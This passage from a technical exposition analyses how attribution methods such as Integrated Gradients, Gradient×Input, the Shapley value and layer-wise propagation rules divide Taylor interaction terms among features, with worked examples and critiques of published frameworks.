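Next, put this into the inclusion-exclusion formula for $f_S$ and collect everything that belongs to the same set $L$:

$$f_S(x) = \sum_{T \subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}F(x_T) = \sum_{L \subseteq S}\Bigl[\sum_{L \subseteq T \subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\Bigr]\sum_{\kappa \in \Omega_L} I(\kappa).$$

The bracket contains the same alternating signs as before. They cancel whenever $L$ is smaller than $S$, and for $L = S$ the bracket is 1, so only the terms in $\Omega_S$ remain. (Regrouping an infinite sum like this is safe if the series converges absolutely at $x$.)

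In the example, only the term for $(1,0)$ is nonzero at the input $(1,0)$, so the output there is 3. At $(0,1)$ every term is zero. Inclusion-exclusion then removes the independent effect of $x_1$, giving $(3 + 1 + 2) - 3 - 0 + 0 = 1 + 2$.

Deng and colleagues had already proved the result for sets of two or more features, by a shorter route. It follows from the fact that $F(x_T)$ is $F(b)$ plus the generic effects of all nonempty sets inside $T$, because Harsanyi dividends are known to be the only numbers with this property. They argue that the match with an established game-theoretic measure makes both the generic effects and the individual Taylor terms trustworthy. This is fair for the generic effects, but the theorem concerns only the sum over $\Omega_S$, and any other way of dividing the synergy would give the same sum. The individual terms have to be justified by what we can learn from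 them about the function.

### What the split adds

The function $G = 3x_1 + 3x_1x_2$ and the running example $F$ both give 0, 3, 0 and 6 at the four combinations of baseline and input values. They therefore have the same synergies and the same Shapley values at $(1,1)$, and no method that only switches features on and off at this input can tell them apart. Their Taylor terms differ, however. The pair's synergy of 3 is a single term in $G$, but in $F$ it is the sum of two terms, 1 and 2.

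The difference appears between the baseline and the input. Halving the distance of $x_1$ from its baseline halves a term with $\kappa_1 = 1$ and reduces a term with $\kappa_1 = 2$ to a quarter. At $(\tfrac12, 1)$ the two terms of $F$ are therefore each $\tfrac12$, so the synergy in $F$ is 1, while the synergy in $G$ is $1\tfrac12$.

The integral formula for the synergy gives the same split. The mixed derivative of $F$ is $1 + 4x_1$. Over the unit square, its baseline value of 1 integrates to 1, and $4x_1$ integrates to 2. So the first term is what the synergy would be if the mixed derivative stayed at its baseline value, and the second term comes from the derivative's growth with $x_1$.

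Taylor terms can also reveal an interaction when the synergy's value is zero. At $(1,1)$, the synergy of $x_1^2x_2 - x_1x_2$ is zero, but the Taylor terms are $+1$ and $-1$.

Cancellation can also make the terms less informative. Take $F = \sin x_1$ with a zero baseline and the input $2\pi$. The output is 0 at both points, so the feature's effect is 0. Its Taylor terms are roughly 6, −41, 82, −77 and so on, and the full series sums to 0. The sine stays between −1 and 1, so the term of 82 doesn't correspond to any effect in the function's behaviour. Large terms of opposite sign may only mean that powers of the distance from the baseline are an awkward way to describe the function.

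### High degree does not mean many features

The order of a Taylor term is the sum of the entries in its degree vector, which can differ from the number of features that interact. The term $x_1x_2$ is an interaction of order 2. The term $x_1^5$ has order 5 but involves no interaction, because it contains only one feature. A high power of one feature means that the output curves as that feature changes, whatever the other features do.

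Deng, Zou and colleagues (2020) made this distinction within the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives, in an earlier version of the framework, *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods*. They called the second-order terms from the diagonal "independent" because each involves differentiating twice with respect to the same feature. They called the off-diagonal terms, one for each pair of features, "interactive".

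Every term in $\Omega_S$ has a power of at least 1 for each feature in the set $S$, so its order is at least $|S|$. A pair has one possible term of order 2, two of order 3 and three of order 4. Three features have no term below order 3, so an expansion that stops at the second order leaves out every synergy of three or more features. For example, the second-order expansion of the study-room model $3x_{\text{book}} + 2x_{\text{desk}}x_{\text{lamp}}x_{\text{book}}$ around zero keeps only $3x_{\text{book}}$, which gives 3 for a scene where the model's output is 5.

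The number of Taylor terms in a synergy also has little to do with the number of features. In $\alpha + \beta x_1^2 + \gamma\sin x_2 + \delta x_1x_2^2$ with a zero baseline, the synergy of the pair is the single term $\delta x_1x_2^2$, with degree vector $(1,2)$, while the main effect of $x_2$, $\gamma\sin x_2$, has infinitely many terms.

### Terms as AND patterns

Deng and colleagues offer an intuitive reading of a Taylor interaction effect. Suppose a face-recognition network has the term

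$$c\,(x_{\text{eye}} - b_{\text{eye}})^2(x_{\text{nose}} - b_{\text{nose}})(x_{\text{mouth}} - b_{\text{mouth}}).$$

If we replace any one of the three features with its baseline value, the term becomes zero. The eye, nose and mouth therefore form an "AND pattern", which affects the output only when all three are present.

This is correct for masking, but it applies equally to every term in $\Omega_S$ and to the synergy itself, so it gives no reason to treat $x_1x_2$ and $2x_1^2x_2$ as separate patterns. The features are also usually continuous, so an AND pattern can be partly present. In the face example, when an eye is halfway between its baseline and input values, a quarter of the effect remains.

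"Present" here means only "different from the baseline". Deng and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that an all-black baseline favours white pixels and neglects black ones, even when the object of interest is black. An exactly black pixel has zero distance from that baseline, so every Taylor term that involves it is zero and it can't belong to any AND pattern.

A model can have a nonzero interaction term without detecting a combination of features. Suppose a model computes an OR, outputting 1 if a picture contains a stove, a fridge, or both, and 0 otherwise. Let $x_1$ be 1 if a stove is present and 0 if not, and define $x_2$ the same way for a fridge. The output is then $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$. The last term meets the definition of an AND pattern, but it only corrects for double counting when both objects are present.

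A more basic limit is that each coefficient depends only on derivatives at $b$. In the running example, the mixed derivative is five times as large at the input as at the baseline, so the $(1,1)$ term understates how strongly the features interact near the input by a factor of five. The higher-order terms contain the rest of the information, and we need all of them to recover the function away from the baseline. For an image classifier, $b$ may be an all-black picture, and the network's individual derivatives there may not mean much.

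Moving the baseline therefore changes the terms, sometimes in ways that the formula doesn't suggest. With the baseline $(0, \tfrac12)$ instead of $(0,0)$, the running example has four nonzero terms at $(1,1)$:

| $\kappa$ | $I(\kappa)$ with $b = (0,0)$ | $I(\kappa)$ with $b = (0,\tfrac12)$ |
|---|---|---|
| $(1,0)$ | 3 | 7/2 |
| $(2,0)$ | 0 | 1 |
| $(1,1)$ | 1 | 1/2 |
| $(2,1)$ | 2 | 1 |

The terms add up to the main effect of $4\tfrac12$ and the synergy of $1\tfrac12$ found earlier for this baseline. The main effect has a new second-order term, although $F$ as written contains no multiple of $x_1^2$ alone. This term comes from $2x_1^2x_2$, because $x_2$ is now $\tfrac12$ at the baseline.

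### From seven methods to fourteen

In their 2020 framework, Deng and colleagues replaced the deep network with its Taylor approximation because a polynomial is much easier to divide among features. Each feature gets all of its own independent terms. An interactive term goes only to the features involved, and their shares must add up to the whole term. Seven attribution methods fitted this scheme, including Gradient×Input, IG and Occlusion-1.

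A year later, *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) doubled the number of methods covered to fourteen and described attribution as deciding individual payoffs in a coalition. The 2023 paper added the proof that generic interaction effects are Harsanyi dividends and moved the point around which the Taylor series is expanded.

Both earlier versions expanded around the input $x$ toward the baseline $b$. Deng and colleagues now expand around $b$, which they call more standard. This changes which terms count as interactions. Occlusion-1 was the sum of a feature's independent terms alone in 2020, but in the 2023 version it also includes every interaction that involves the feature.

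Both statements are correct. Occluding $x_1$ in the running example lowers the output from 6 to 0. In the expansion around $b$, this drop of 6 consists of the independent term 3 and the interaction terms 1 and 2. In the expansion around $x = (1,1)$, only $x_1$ moves away from the expansion point, so all terms involving a change in $x_2$ are zero. The first derivative in $x_1$ is 8 and half the second derivative is 2, so a step of $-1$ changes the output by $-8 + 2 = -6$. This whole change counts as independent, although the slope is as large as 8 only because $x_2$ is present.

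The same proof with $x$ and $b$ swapped gives the sums of the older terms. A single feature's terms sum to its pure effect when the expansion is around $b$, and to minus its full effect when it is around $x$, because the path then runs from the input to the baseline. For $x_1$, the pure effect is 3 and the full effect is 6. So the claim that a method uses "only independent effects" is ambiguous unless the expansion point is given.

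In 2023, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn derived the same decomposition from model outputs and axioms instead of a Taylor series. Fumagalli and colleagues connect the two approaches by describing Taylor interactions as a finer breakdown of the baseline fANOVA effects. This breakdown requires a model that equals its Taylor series, whereas the synergies exist for any model one can evaluate.

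## How do Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients share out an interaction?

Gradient×Input, IG and the Shapley value are all linear in the model. If $F = G + H$, the scores for $F$ are the scores for $G$ plus the scores for $H$. When $F$ equals its Taylor series around the baseline, we can therefore score each Taylor term separately and add up the results:

$$a_i = \sum_{\kappa} w_i(\kappa)\,I(\kappa).$$

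Each method multiplies a term by the weight $w_i(\kappa)$ to get that term's contribution to feature $i$'s attribution. The three methods use the same terms and differ only in these weights, which we can find by applying each method to a single term.

### One term at a time

Write $|\kappa| = \kappa_1 + \cdots + \kappa_n$ for the total degree of a term. As a function of the input, the term is a constant times the product of the powers $(x_j - b_j)^{\kappa_j}$. Differentiating in $x_i$ brings down a factor $\kappa_i$ and lowers the power of $x_i - b_i$ by one. Gradient×Input then multiplies by $x_i - b_i$, which restores the power:

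$$(x_i - b_i)\,\frac{\partial I(\kappa)}{\partial x_i} = \kappa_i\,I(\kappa).$$

The weight is therefore $\kappa_i$, as Fumagalli and colleagues also find. The argument holds only if the multiplier is the distance from the baseline used in the expansion. In the original version of the method, that baseline is zero.

IG takes the derivative at every point $b + t(x-b)$ on the line from baseline to input. At such a point each distance is $t$ times its final value, so the whole term is $t^{|\kappa|}$ times its final value. The derivative has one factor fewer and is $t^{|\kappa|-1}$ times its final value. Averaging over the line gives

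$$\kappa_i\,I(\kappa)\int_0^1 t^{|\kappa|-1}\,dt = \frac{\kappa_i}{|\kappa|}\,I(\kappa).$$

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, Deng and colleagues and Fumagalli and colleagues all arrive at this weight. (In one step, Fumagalli and colleagues print the exponent as $|\kappa|$ instead of $|\kappa|-1$, which would give $\kappa_i/(|\kappa|+1)$, but their final formula is correct.)

The Shapley value treats a Taylor term exactly as it treats a synergy, giving each of the term's $|S|$ features a share of $1/|S|$, regardless of the powers they are raised to.

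| Method | Weight of a feature in the term | Sum of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | $\kappa_i$ | $\lvert\kappa\rvert$ |
| Integrated Gradients | $\kappa_i/\lvert\kappa\rvert$ | 1 |
| Shapley value | $1/\lvert S\rvert$ | 1 |
| Occlusion-1 | 1 | $\lvert S\rvert$ |

All four methods give nothing to a feature that isn't in the term. Deng and colleagues illustrate the weights with the term $x_1^2x_2x_3^2$. IG gives the three features $\tfrac25$, $\tfrac15$ and $\tfrac25$ of the term, and the Shapley value gives them $\tfrac13$ each. Gradient×Input would give them 2, 1 and 2 times the term, which adds up to five times the term.

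If a term contains only one feature, then $\kappa_i = |\kappa|$, and both IG and the Shapley value give that feature the whole term. They therefore agree on main effects and can differ only on interactions whose features have different powers. In the study-room model, $3x_{\text{book}} + 2x_{\text{desk}}x_{\text{lamp}}x_{\text{book}}$, no feature has a power above 1, so IG and the Shapley value give identical scores, and Gradient×Input gives the same scores as Occlusion-1.

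### The running example, term by term

At $x = (1,1)$, the three terms of the running example have values 3, 1 and 2. Each cell below shows the term's attribution to $x_1$, then to $x_2$.

| Term | $\kappa$ | Value | Gradient×Input | IG | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3x_1$ | $(1,0)$ | 3 | 3, 0 | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
| $x_1x_2$ | $(1,1)$ | 1 | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| $2x_1^2x_2$ | $(2,1)$ | 2 | 4, 2 | 4/3, 2/3 | 1, 1 |
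| Total | | 6 | 8, 3 | 29/6, 7/6 | 9/2, 3/2 |

The totals in the table match the scores computed earlier from the definitions. All three methods treat $3x_1$ the same way. IG and the Shapley value also split $x_1x_2$ the same way, so the difference of $\tfrac13$ between their scores for $x_1$ comes entirely from $2x_1^2x_2$, the only term with unequal powers.

### Why Gradient×Input overcounts

A term of degree $d$ grows like $t^d$ along the line from baseline to input, so its slope at the end is $d$ times its average slope. IG uses the average slope, so the features' shares of each term add up to the term, and completeness follows. Gradient×Input uses the slope at the end, so the shares add up to $d$ times the term.

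In the running example, the degree-2 term contributes 2 instead of 1, and the degree-3 term contributes 6 instead of 2. The total excess of 5 is the difference between the sum of the Gradient×Input scores (11) and the output (6).

Gradient×Input scores can also add up to more than the output when a feature is raised to a power above 1, even without an interaction. For $F = x_1^2$ at $x_1 = 1$ with a zero baseline, the output is 1 but the score is 2. For $F = x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$, the scores also total 2 for an output of 1, but this is because each feature gets full credit for the shared term.

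Fumagalli and colleagues compare Gradient×Input with the full effect, which counts every synergy involving the feature once. They classify the method as "more than full" because $\kappa_i$ is at least 1 whenever the feature occurs in a term. If a feature has power 1 in all its terms, its score equals the full effect. In the running example, both are 3 for $x_2$. For $x_1$, the score is 8 and the full effect is 6, because the squared term counts twice.

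The label describes the weights, however, and the score itself can be smaller than the full effect. Take

$$F = (2x_1 - x_1^2)\,x_2$$

at $(1,1)$ with a zero baseline. The output is 1 and removing either feature brings it down to 0, so both full effects are 1. The Taylor terms are $+2$ and $-1$. Gradient×Input gives $x_1$ a score of $1\cdot 2 - 2\cdot 1 = 0$, although the output depends entirely on $x_1$ being present. The function levels off in $x_1$ at the input, and in Taylor terms levelling off means that terms of higher degree have the opposite sign. The larger weight on the negative term then cancels the positive one. IG gives $\tfrac12\cdot 2 - \tfrac23\cdot 1 = \tfrac13$ to $x_1$ and $\tfrac12\cdot 2 - \tfrac13\cdot 1 = \tfrac23$ to $x_2$, which add up to 1.

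### Two accounts of the same gradient

Deng and colleagues describe Gradient×Input quite differently. In their account, the method treats the network as a linear model and uses a single first-order Taylor term for each feature. They write the score as

$$a_i = \phi(\kappa) = \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(x)\;x_i,$$

where $\kappa$ has a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere, and $\phi(\kappa)$ is their notation for a Taylor term with only one feature. On this account the method ignores everything of higher order, whereas on the other account it counts the higher orders too heavily.

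The two sides of the formula do not match if $\phi(\kappa)$ is a term of $F$ itself. Deng and colleagues define $\phi(\kappa)$ using the derivative at the baseline, while the right side uses the derivative at the input. In the running example, the first-order terms around $b$ are 3 and 0, but the Gradient×Input scores are 8 and 3.

There are two ways to make the formula correct. One is to read $\phi(\kappa)$ as a term of the linear model that stands in for $F$:

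$$g(y) = F(b) + \sum_{i=1}^n \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(x)\,(y_i - b_i).$$

This model matches the true output at the baseline and uses the slopes found at the input. Besides the constant, it has only first-order terms, which are exactly the Gradient×Input scores. Deng and colleagues explicitly use this kind of model to analyse Grad-CAM, a method that applies a similar product of gradient and activation to an internal layer of an image network. But $g$ can be a poor model of $F$. In the running example, it gives 11 at the input, where the true output is 6.

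The other way is to expand $F$ around the input instead of the baseline, as Deng and colleagues did in earlier versions of their framework. The displacement is then $b - x$, and the first-order term for feature $i$ is

$$(b_i - x_i)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(x),$$

which is Gradient×Input with the sign reversed. Around $x = (1,1)$, the running example has first-order terms $-8$ and $-3$ and higher-order terms $2$, $5$ and $-2$. Together they give $-6$, the change in output from input to baseline. The higher-order terms that Gradient×Input leaves out add up to 5, the same 5 that the other account attributes to overcounting.

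What the method "uses" therefore depends on both the point where the gradient is taken and the point around which $F$ is expanded:

| Gradient taken at | Terms used, expanding around $b$ | Terms used, expanding around $x$ |
|---|---|---|
| the input $x$ | all terms with feature $i$, weight $\kappa_i$ | one first-order term, sign reversed |
| the baseline $b$ | one first-order term | all terms with feature $i$, weight $\kappa_i$, sign reversed |

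Gradient×Input belongs in the first row. Fumagalli and colleagues' $\kappa_i$ weights describe it correctly when the expansion is around the baseline. Describing it as first-order requires either expanding around the input or using the stand-in model.

Fumagalli and colleagues mention a special case in which Gradient×Input equals the main effect of feature $x_i$, which occurs when $F$ is linear in $x_i$ around the input and the higher-order derivatives vanish. These must include the mixed derivatives, because the function $x_1x_2$ is linear in $x_1$, but at $(1,1)$ Gradient×Input gives $x_1$ a score of 1 while its main effect is 0.

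The assessment of Gradient×Input depends on which account is used. Deng and colleagues check, among other things, whether a method distributes each Taylor term completely and without repetition. In their table, Gradient×Input passes this check and fails only because it approximates the network badly. With the $\kappa_i$ weights, it also fails this check, because it distributes $2x_1^2x_2$ three times over.

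No such disagreement arises for IG or the Shapley value. Reversing the line from $b$ to $x$ only changes the sign of the IG scores, so the weights $\kappa_i/|\kappa|$ apply equally to an expansion around $x$. In the running example, the terms around $x$ give $x_1$

$$-8 + 2 + \tfrac12\cdot 5 + \tfrac23\cdot(-2) = -\tfrac{29}{6},$$

which is its IG score with the sign reversed. The equal shares of the Shapley value carry over in the same way and give $-8 + 2 + \tfrac52 - 1 = -\tfrac92$.

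### A hundred to one

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use an extreme case to show how much the powers can matter. Let

$$F = (x_1 - b_1)^{100}(x_2 - b_2),$$

with both features at a distance of 2 from the baseline. The output is $2^{101}$ and the function is a single Taylor term. The Shapley value gives each feature half, or $2^{100}$. IG gives $\tfrac{100}{101}$ of the output to $x_1$ and $\tfrac{1}{101}$ to $x_2$. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call the equal split unsophisticated and intuitively wrong, given that we know how the function works, and find the IG split much more equitable.

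The Shapley value has to split this interaction equally, because the function being explained has the same outputs as $2^{99}(x_1-b_1)(x_2-b_2)$ at all four combinations of baseline and input values, and an equal split seems natural for that second function.

IG responds to how sensitive the output is to each feature along the line. At any point on it, increasing the distance of $x_1$ from its baseline by 1% multiplies the output by $1.01^{100}$, or about 2.7, while doing the same to $x_2$ multiplies it by 1.01. As the change shrinks, the ratio of the two effects approaches 100 to 1. Yet removing either feature removes the entire output. The two methods measure different things, and whether the unequal split is preferable depends on which of them one wants to measure.

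Gradient×Input also gives a ratio of 100 to 1, but its scores are $100\cdot 2^{101}$ and $2^{101}$, which sum to 101 times the output. For a single term, IG and Gradient×Input always give the same proportions, because both multiply the term by each input's power and IG then divides by the sum of the powers. With several terms of different degrees, the proportions generally differ, because IG divides each term by its own degree.

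IG is also complete only if the integral is computed accurately. In this example, about 64% of the output builds up in the last 1% of the line. Averaging the gradient over 20 equally spaced points that end at the input makes the scores about five times too large. Their ratio is still correct, because both derivatives grow at the same rate along the line.

Finally, the weights $\kappa_i/|\kappa|$ come from the straight line. Suppose that $x_2$ lags behind, having covered only the fraction $t^2$ of its distance when $x_1$ has covered $t$. The same integration then gives

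$$\frac{\kappa_1}{\kappa_1 + 2\kappa_2} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{2\kappa_2}{\kappa_1 + 2\kappa_2}.$$

These shares still add up to 1, but $x_1x_2$ now splits 1 to 2. The powers determine how a term is divided only if all features move at the same relative speed.

### What the scores for monomials determine

So far we have added up scores over all Taylor terms, of which there may be infinitely many. Linearity justifies this only for finite sums. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn supply the missing condition as an axiom. Let $T_l$ be the Taylor polynomial of $F$ around $b$ that keeps all terms up to degree $l$. A method $A$ satisfies the axiom if

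$$\lim_{l\to\infty} A(T_l) = A(F).$$

In words, if polynomials approximate the model ever more closely, their attributions must approach the model's attribution.

They then prove that the scores of a linear method satisfying this axiom are fixed for every such $F$ once one knows its scores for the monomials $(y-b)^\kappa$, which are Taylor terms without their constants. The proof is short. Each $T_l$ is a finite sum of monomials, so by linearity

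$$A(T_l) = \sum_{|\kappa|\le l} c_\kappa\,A\bigl((y-b)^\kappa\bigr),$$

where $c_\kappa$ is the derivative of $F$ at $b$ divided by the factorials. Letting $l$ grow gives $A(F)$, and nothing on the right depends on the method except its scores for monomials.

IG is therefore the only attribution method that is linear, satisfies the continuity axiom and gives feature $i$ the share $\kappa_i/|\kappa|$ of every monomial. To show that IG satisfies the axiom, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use the fact that the partial derivatives of $T_l$ converge uniformly to those of $F$, so their averages along the line also converge. By the same fact, the axiom holds for Gradient×Input, which uses the derivative at one point, and for the Shapley value, which uses finitely many outputs. Each is therefore the only linear method that satisfies the axiom and divides monomials according to its own weights.

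Lundstrom and Razaviyayn state the theorem for all real-analytic functions on a box, meaning functions that equal a Taylor series near each point, but it needs a slightly stronger condition. A real-analytic function need not equal its series around $b$ throughout the box. For example, $1/(1+x^2)$ is analytic everywhere, but its series around 0 diverges at $x = 2$. IG is well defined there, but the scores of the Taylor polynomials do not converge. The theorem holds for functions $F$ whose series around $b$ converges to $F$ on the whole box.

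The Shapley value has a similar characterisation that does not involve Taylor series. It is the only linear attribution method that divides every synergy function equally among its features. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn credit this result to a 1997 paper by Michel Grabisch. It needs no continuity axiom because there are only $2^n$ synergies.

These theorems identify a method by its weights but give no reason to choose those weights. Completeness only requires the shares of each monomial to add up to 1, and the null-feature axiom only rules out shares for absent features. One could instead use the weights $\kappa_i^2/\sum_j\kappa_j^2$, which would split $x_1^2x_2$ in the ratio 4 to 1 rather than 2 to 1. This method would also be linear, complete and continuous in the required sense. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn accept this and doubt that a single best method exists. They present the theorem as reducing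 a question about all analytic functions to a question about monomials.

### In what sense gradient methods are finer

Fumagalli and colleagues say that one limitation of their framework is that some gradient-based methods summarise derivatives at a finer level than the effects of baseline fANOVA. Whether this is true depends on whether an "effect" is the number $f_S(x)$ at the input being explained or the function $f_S$ over all inputs.

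Take the numbers first. The functions $x_1x_2$ and $x_1^2x_2$ have the same effects at $(1,1)$ with a zero baseline. Both main effects are 0 and the synergy of the pair is 1. The attributions are as follows:

| Function | Shapley value | IG | Gradient×Input |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1x_2$ | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 1 |
| $x_1^2x_2$ | 1/2, 1/2 | 2/3, 1/3 | 2, 1 |

The Shapley value is the same for both functions because it is a fixed weighted sum of the effects $f_S(x)$. IG and Gradient×Input each give the two functions different scores, so no formula can compute those scores from the effects at $x$ alone. In this sense, gradient methods use finer detail than fANOVA.

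With the effects as functions, the situation is different. The functions $x_1x_2$ and $x_1^2x_2$ are themselves the synergies of the pair, and they are not the same function. In general $F$ is the sum of its effects, so linearity gives

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(F) = \sum_{S \ni i} \mathrm{IG}_i(f_S).$$

Only sets containing $i$ appear, because $f_S$ depends only on the features in $S$. For each nonempty $S$, the IG scores of $f_S$ add up to $f_S(x)$. IG therefore splits $F$ into the same synergies as the Shapley value, then divides each $f_S$ among the features in $S$ according to how $f_S$ behaves between $b$ and $x$. The fANOVA effects, taken as functions, are enough to compute IG. The Taylor terms are a convenient way to write those functions and add no information about $F$.

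IG's split of a synergy depends on the slope in each direction along the straight line, so it also depends on values just off the line. For example, $x_1^2x_2$ and $x_1x_2^2$ both equal $t^3$ at the point $(t,t)$, but at $(1,1)$ IG splits the first 2 to 1 between $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the second 1 to 2.

IG divides each Taylor term separately, so a feature's share of a whole synergy can vary with the input. Deng and colleagues write this share as the total that feature $i$ receives from the terms in $\Omega_S$, divided by the synergy. In the running example, $x_1$ receives $\tfrac{11}{6}$ of the 3 units at $(1,1)$, which is 61%. At $(\tfrac12,1)$ the two interaction terms are equal and the share of $x_1$ is 58%. At $(2,1)$ the squared term is four times as large as the other, and the share rises to 63%. The share changes because the relative sizes of the terms change, while IG divides each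 term in the same proportions at all three inputs.

The fraction can also be undefined. The two terms of $x_1^2x_2 - x_1x_2$ cancel in the output at $(1,1)$, so the synergy is zero and the Shapley value gives both features zero. The terms do not cancel in the IG scores, which are $\tfrac23 - \tfrac12 = \tfrac16$ for $x_1$ and $\tfrac13 - \tfrac12 = -\tfrac16$ for $x_2$. These scores add up to zero, as completeness requires, but they cannot be expressed as fractions of the synergy, because that would mean dividing by zero.

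How IG splits an interaction depends partly on how one codes the features. Suppose a model computes the volume of a box with a square base, and the baseline is zero. If the features are the side length $s$ and the height $h$, the model is $s^2h$ and IG splits the volume 2 to 1 between $s$ and $h$. If the first feature is instead the base area $a = s^2$, the model is $ah$ and IG splits the volume equally. The Shapley value gives an equal split both times, because recoding a feature does not change the model's outputs with the feature present or absent.

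### In what sense their output is coarser

IG uses more detail than the numbers $f_S(x)$, but it returns less. With $n$ features, baseline fANOVA has $2^n$ effects at an input and IG gives $n$ scores. The functions

$$x_1x_2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tfrac12(x_1 + x_2)$$

both receive the IG scores $\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$ at $(1,1)$. The first is entirely an interaction and the second has no interaction at all. The effects tell them apart immediately, since the numbers for $x_1$, $x_2$ and the pair are 0, 0 and 1 in the first case and $\tfrac12$, $\tfrac12$ and 0 in the second.

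One therefore cannot work out the IG scores at $x$ from the effects at $x$, as $x_1x_2$ and $x_1^2x_2$ showed, or the effects from the IG scores. The Shapley value does follow from the effects at $x$, so it can lose information but not add any.

Gradient×Input does distinguish the two functions above, giving scores of 1 and 1 to the product and $\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$ to the average. But it gives the plain sum $x_1 + x_2$ the same scores as the product. Checking the total separates these two, because the scores add up to 2 while the product's output is only 1. This check can't help with IG, because its scores always add up to the change in output.

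The loss occurs because we look at only one input. If we halve both features, the IG scores of the average fall from $\tfrac12$ to $\tfrac14$, while those of the product fall to $\tfrac18$. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that the IG score, as a function of the input, has a Taylor series with terms $\tfrac{\kappa_i}{|\kappa|}I(\kappa)$. This series contains a rescaled copy of every term of $F$ that involves feature $i$, and differentiating the score can recover those terms.

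## Do methods that pass scores back layer by layer follow the same rules?

The weights found so far belong to methods that treat the network as a single function of its features. Fumagalli and colleagues distinguish these from methods that start with a score for the output and pass it back one layer at a time until it reaches the features. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), Deep Taylor, DeepLIFT and Deep SHAP all work this way. Their rules look quite different from the formulas for IG or the Shapley value, but within one layer several of them use the same weights.

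### Passing a score back through one unit

A typical layer consists of units that each compute a weighted sum and then apply a nonlinear function $\sigma$, the activation function:

$$y = \sigma(z), \qquad z = s + \sum_i z_i, \qquad z_i = w_i u_i.$$

Here $u_i$ is an output of the previous layer, $w_i$ is its weight and $s$ is a constant, the bias. Once the unit has a score $a_y$, a propagation rule divides that score among the inputs $u_i$. If an input feeds several units, its score is the sum of the shares from each of them.

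LRP starts from the output $F(x)$. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) proposed DeepLIFT, which starts from $F(x) - F(b)$. DeepLIFT first runs the baseline through the network to find each unit's baseline value. Below, $\Delta$ marks a quantity's value at the input minus its value at the baseline.

| Rule | Amount passed to input $i$ |
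|---|---|
| LRP-ε | $\dfrac{z_i}{z \pm \epsilon}\,a_y$ |
| LRP-αβ | $\alpha\,\dfrac{z_i}{\sum_{N^+} z_j}\,a_y$ if $z_i > 0$, otherwise $\beta\,\dfrac{z_i}{\sum_{N^-} z_j}\,a_y$ |
| Deep Taylor | LRP-αβ with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ |
| DeepLIFT Rescale | $\dfrac{\Delta z_i}{\sum_j \Delta z_j}\,a_y$ |
| DeepLIFT RevealCancel | $\dfrac{\Delta z_i}{\sum_G \Delta z_j}\cdot\dfrac{\Delta y_G}{\Delta y}\,a_y$ |
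| Deep SHAP | $\dfrac{\text{Shapley value of } u_i \text{ for } y}{\Delta y}\,a_y$ |

In LRP-ε, the small number $\epsilon$ takes the sign of $z$ and prevents division by zero. $N^+$ and $N^-$ are the inputs with positive and negative contributions. LRP-αβ preserves the total only if $\alpha + \beta = 1$.

Rescale divides the score among the inputs in proportion to how much each contributes to the change in the weighted sum. It uses the change from the baseline to the input, so it can give nonzero scores even if the function is flat there. In a two-feature version of the earlier ReLU example, $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$ at $(1,1)$ with a zero baseline, Gradient×Input again gives zero. So does Occlusion-1, because removing either feature alone doesn't change the output. Rescale gives each feature $\tfrac12$.

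RevealCancel handles positive and negative contributions separately. It treats the two groups as the players in a two-player game and gives each group its Shapley value, so that the positive group receives

$$\Delta y_+ = \tfrac12\bigl[\sigma(\bar z + \Delta z_+) - \sigma(\bar z)\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[\sigma(\bar z + \Delta z_+ + \Delta z_-) - \sigma(\bar z + \Delta z_-)\bigr],$$

where $\bar z$ is the baseline value of $z$ and $\Delta z_+$ and $\Delta z_-$ are the groups' total contributions. In the table, $G$ is the group that input $i$ belongs to.

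Shrikumar and colleagues introduced RevealCancel because of functions like $\min(x_1, x_2)$, which a network can compute as $x_2 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$. At $(1,3)$, Rescale gives the whole output to $x_1$, as IG does. RevealCancel gives the ReLU unit's positive input, $x_2$, a contribution of $\tfrac12(3 + 2) = 2\tfrac12$ and its negative input, $-x_1$, a contribution of $-\tfrac12$. Because the network subtracts the ReLU's output from $x_2$, $x_2$ gets $3 - 2\tfrac12 = \tfrac12$ and $x_1$ gets $\tfrac12$, which are their Shapley values.

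A single unit is enough to show how far the rules differ. Let a ReLU unit without bias receive contributions of 4, 1 and −3, with a zero baseline, so that its output and its score are both 2. The rules divide this score as follows:

| Rule | Input with 4 | Input with 1 | Input with −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-ε and Rescale | 4 | 1 | −3 |
| LRP-αβ ($\alpha = 2$, $\beta = -1$) | 3.2 | 0.8 | −2 |
| Deep Taylor | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
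| RevealCancel | 2.8 | 0.7 | −1.5 |
| Deep SHAP | 2.83 | 0.83 | −1.67 |

The scores in every row add up to 2. Deep Taylor doesn't assign negative scores, so the third input gets a score of zero even though it lowers the output from 5 to 2.

### The weights within a layer

Deng and colleagues derive Taylor weights for these rules by treating one unit as the output and the previous layer's activations as the features. For Rescale, the weights are those of IG. To see why, note that the Taylor terms of total degree $k$ add up to a constant times

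$$(\Delta z_1 + \cdots + \Delta z_m)^k.$$

If we multiply out this power, a term with $\kappa_i$ factors of $\Delta z_i$ gives input $i$ the share $\kappa_i/k$. These shares add up to the fraction $\Delta z_i / \sum_j \Delta z_j$ of the whole power. This fraction is the same for every $k$, so input $i$ also gets this fraction of $\Delta y$, which is the Rescale rule.

Deep SHAP uses the Shapley value in each layer, so it divides every interaction term equally. RevealCancel gives a group all the terms that involve only its own members and half of every term that involves both groups. It then divides each term within the group according to the powers, as IG does.

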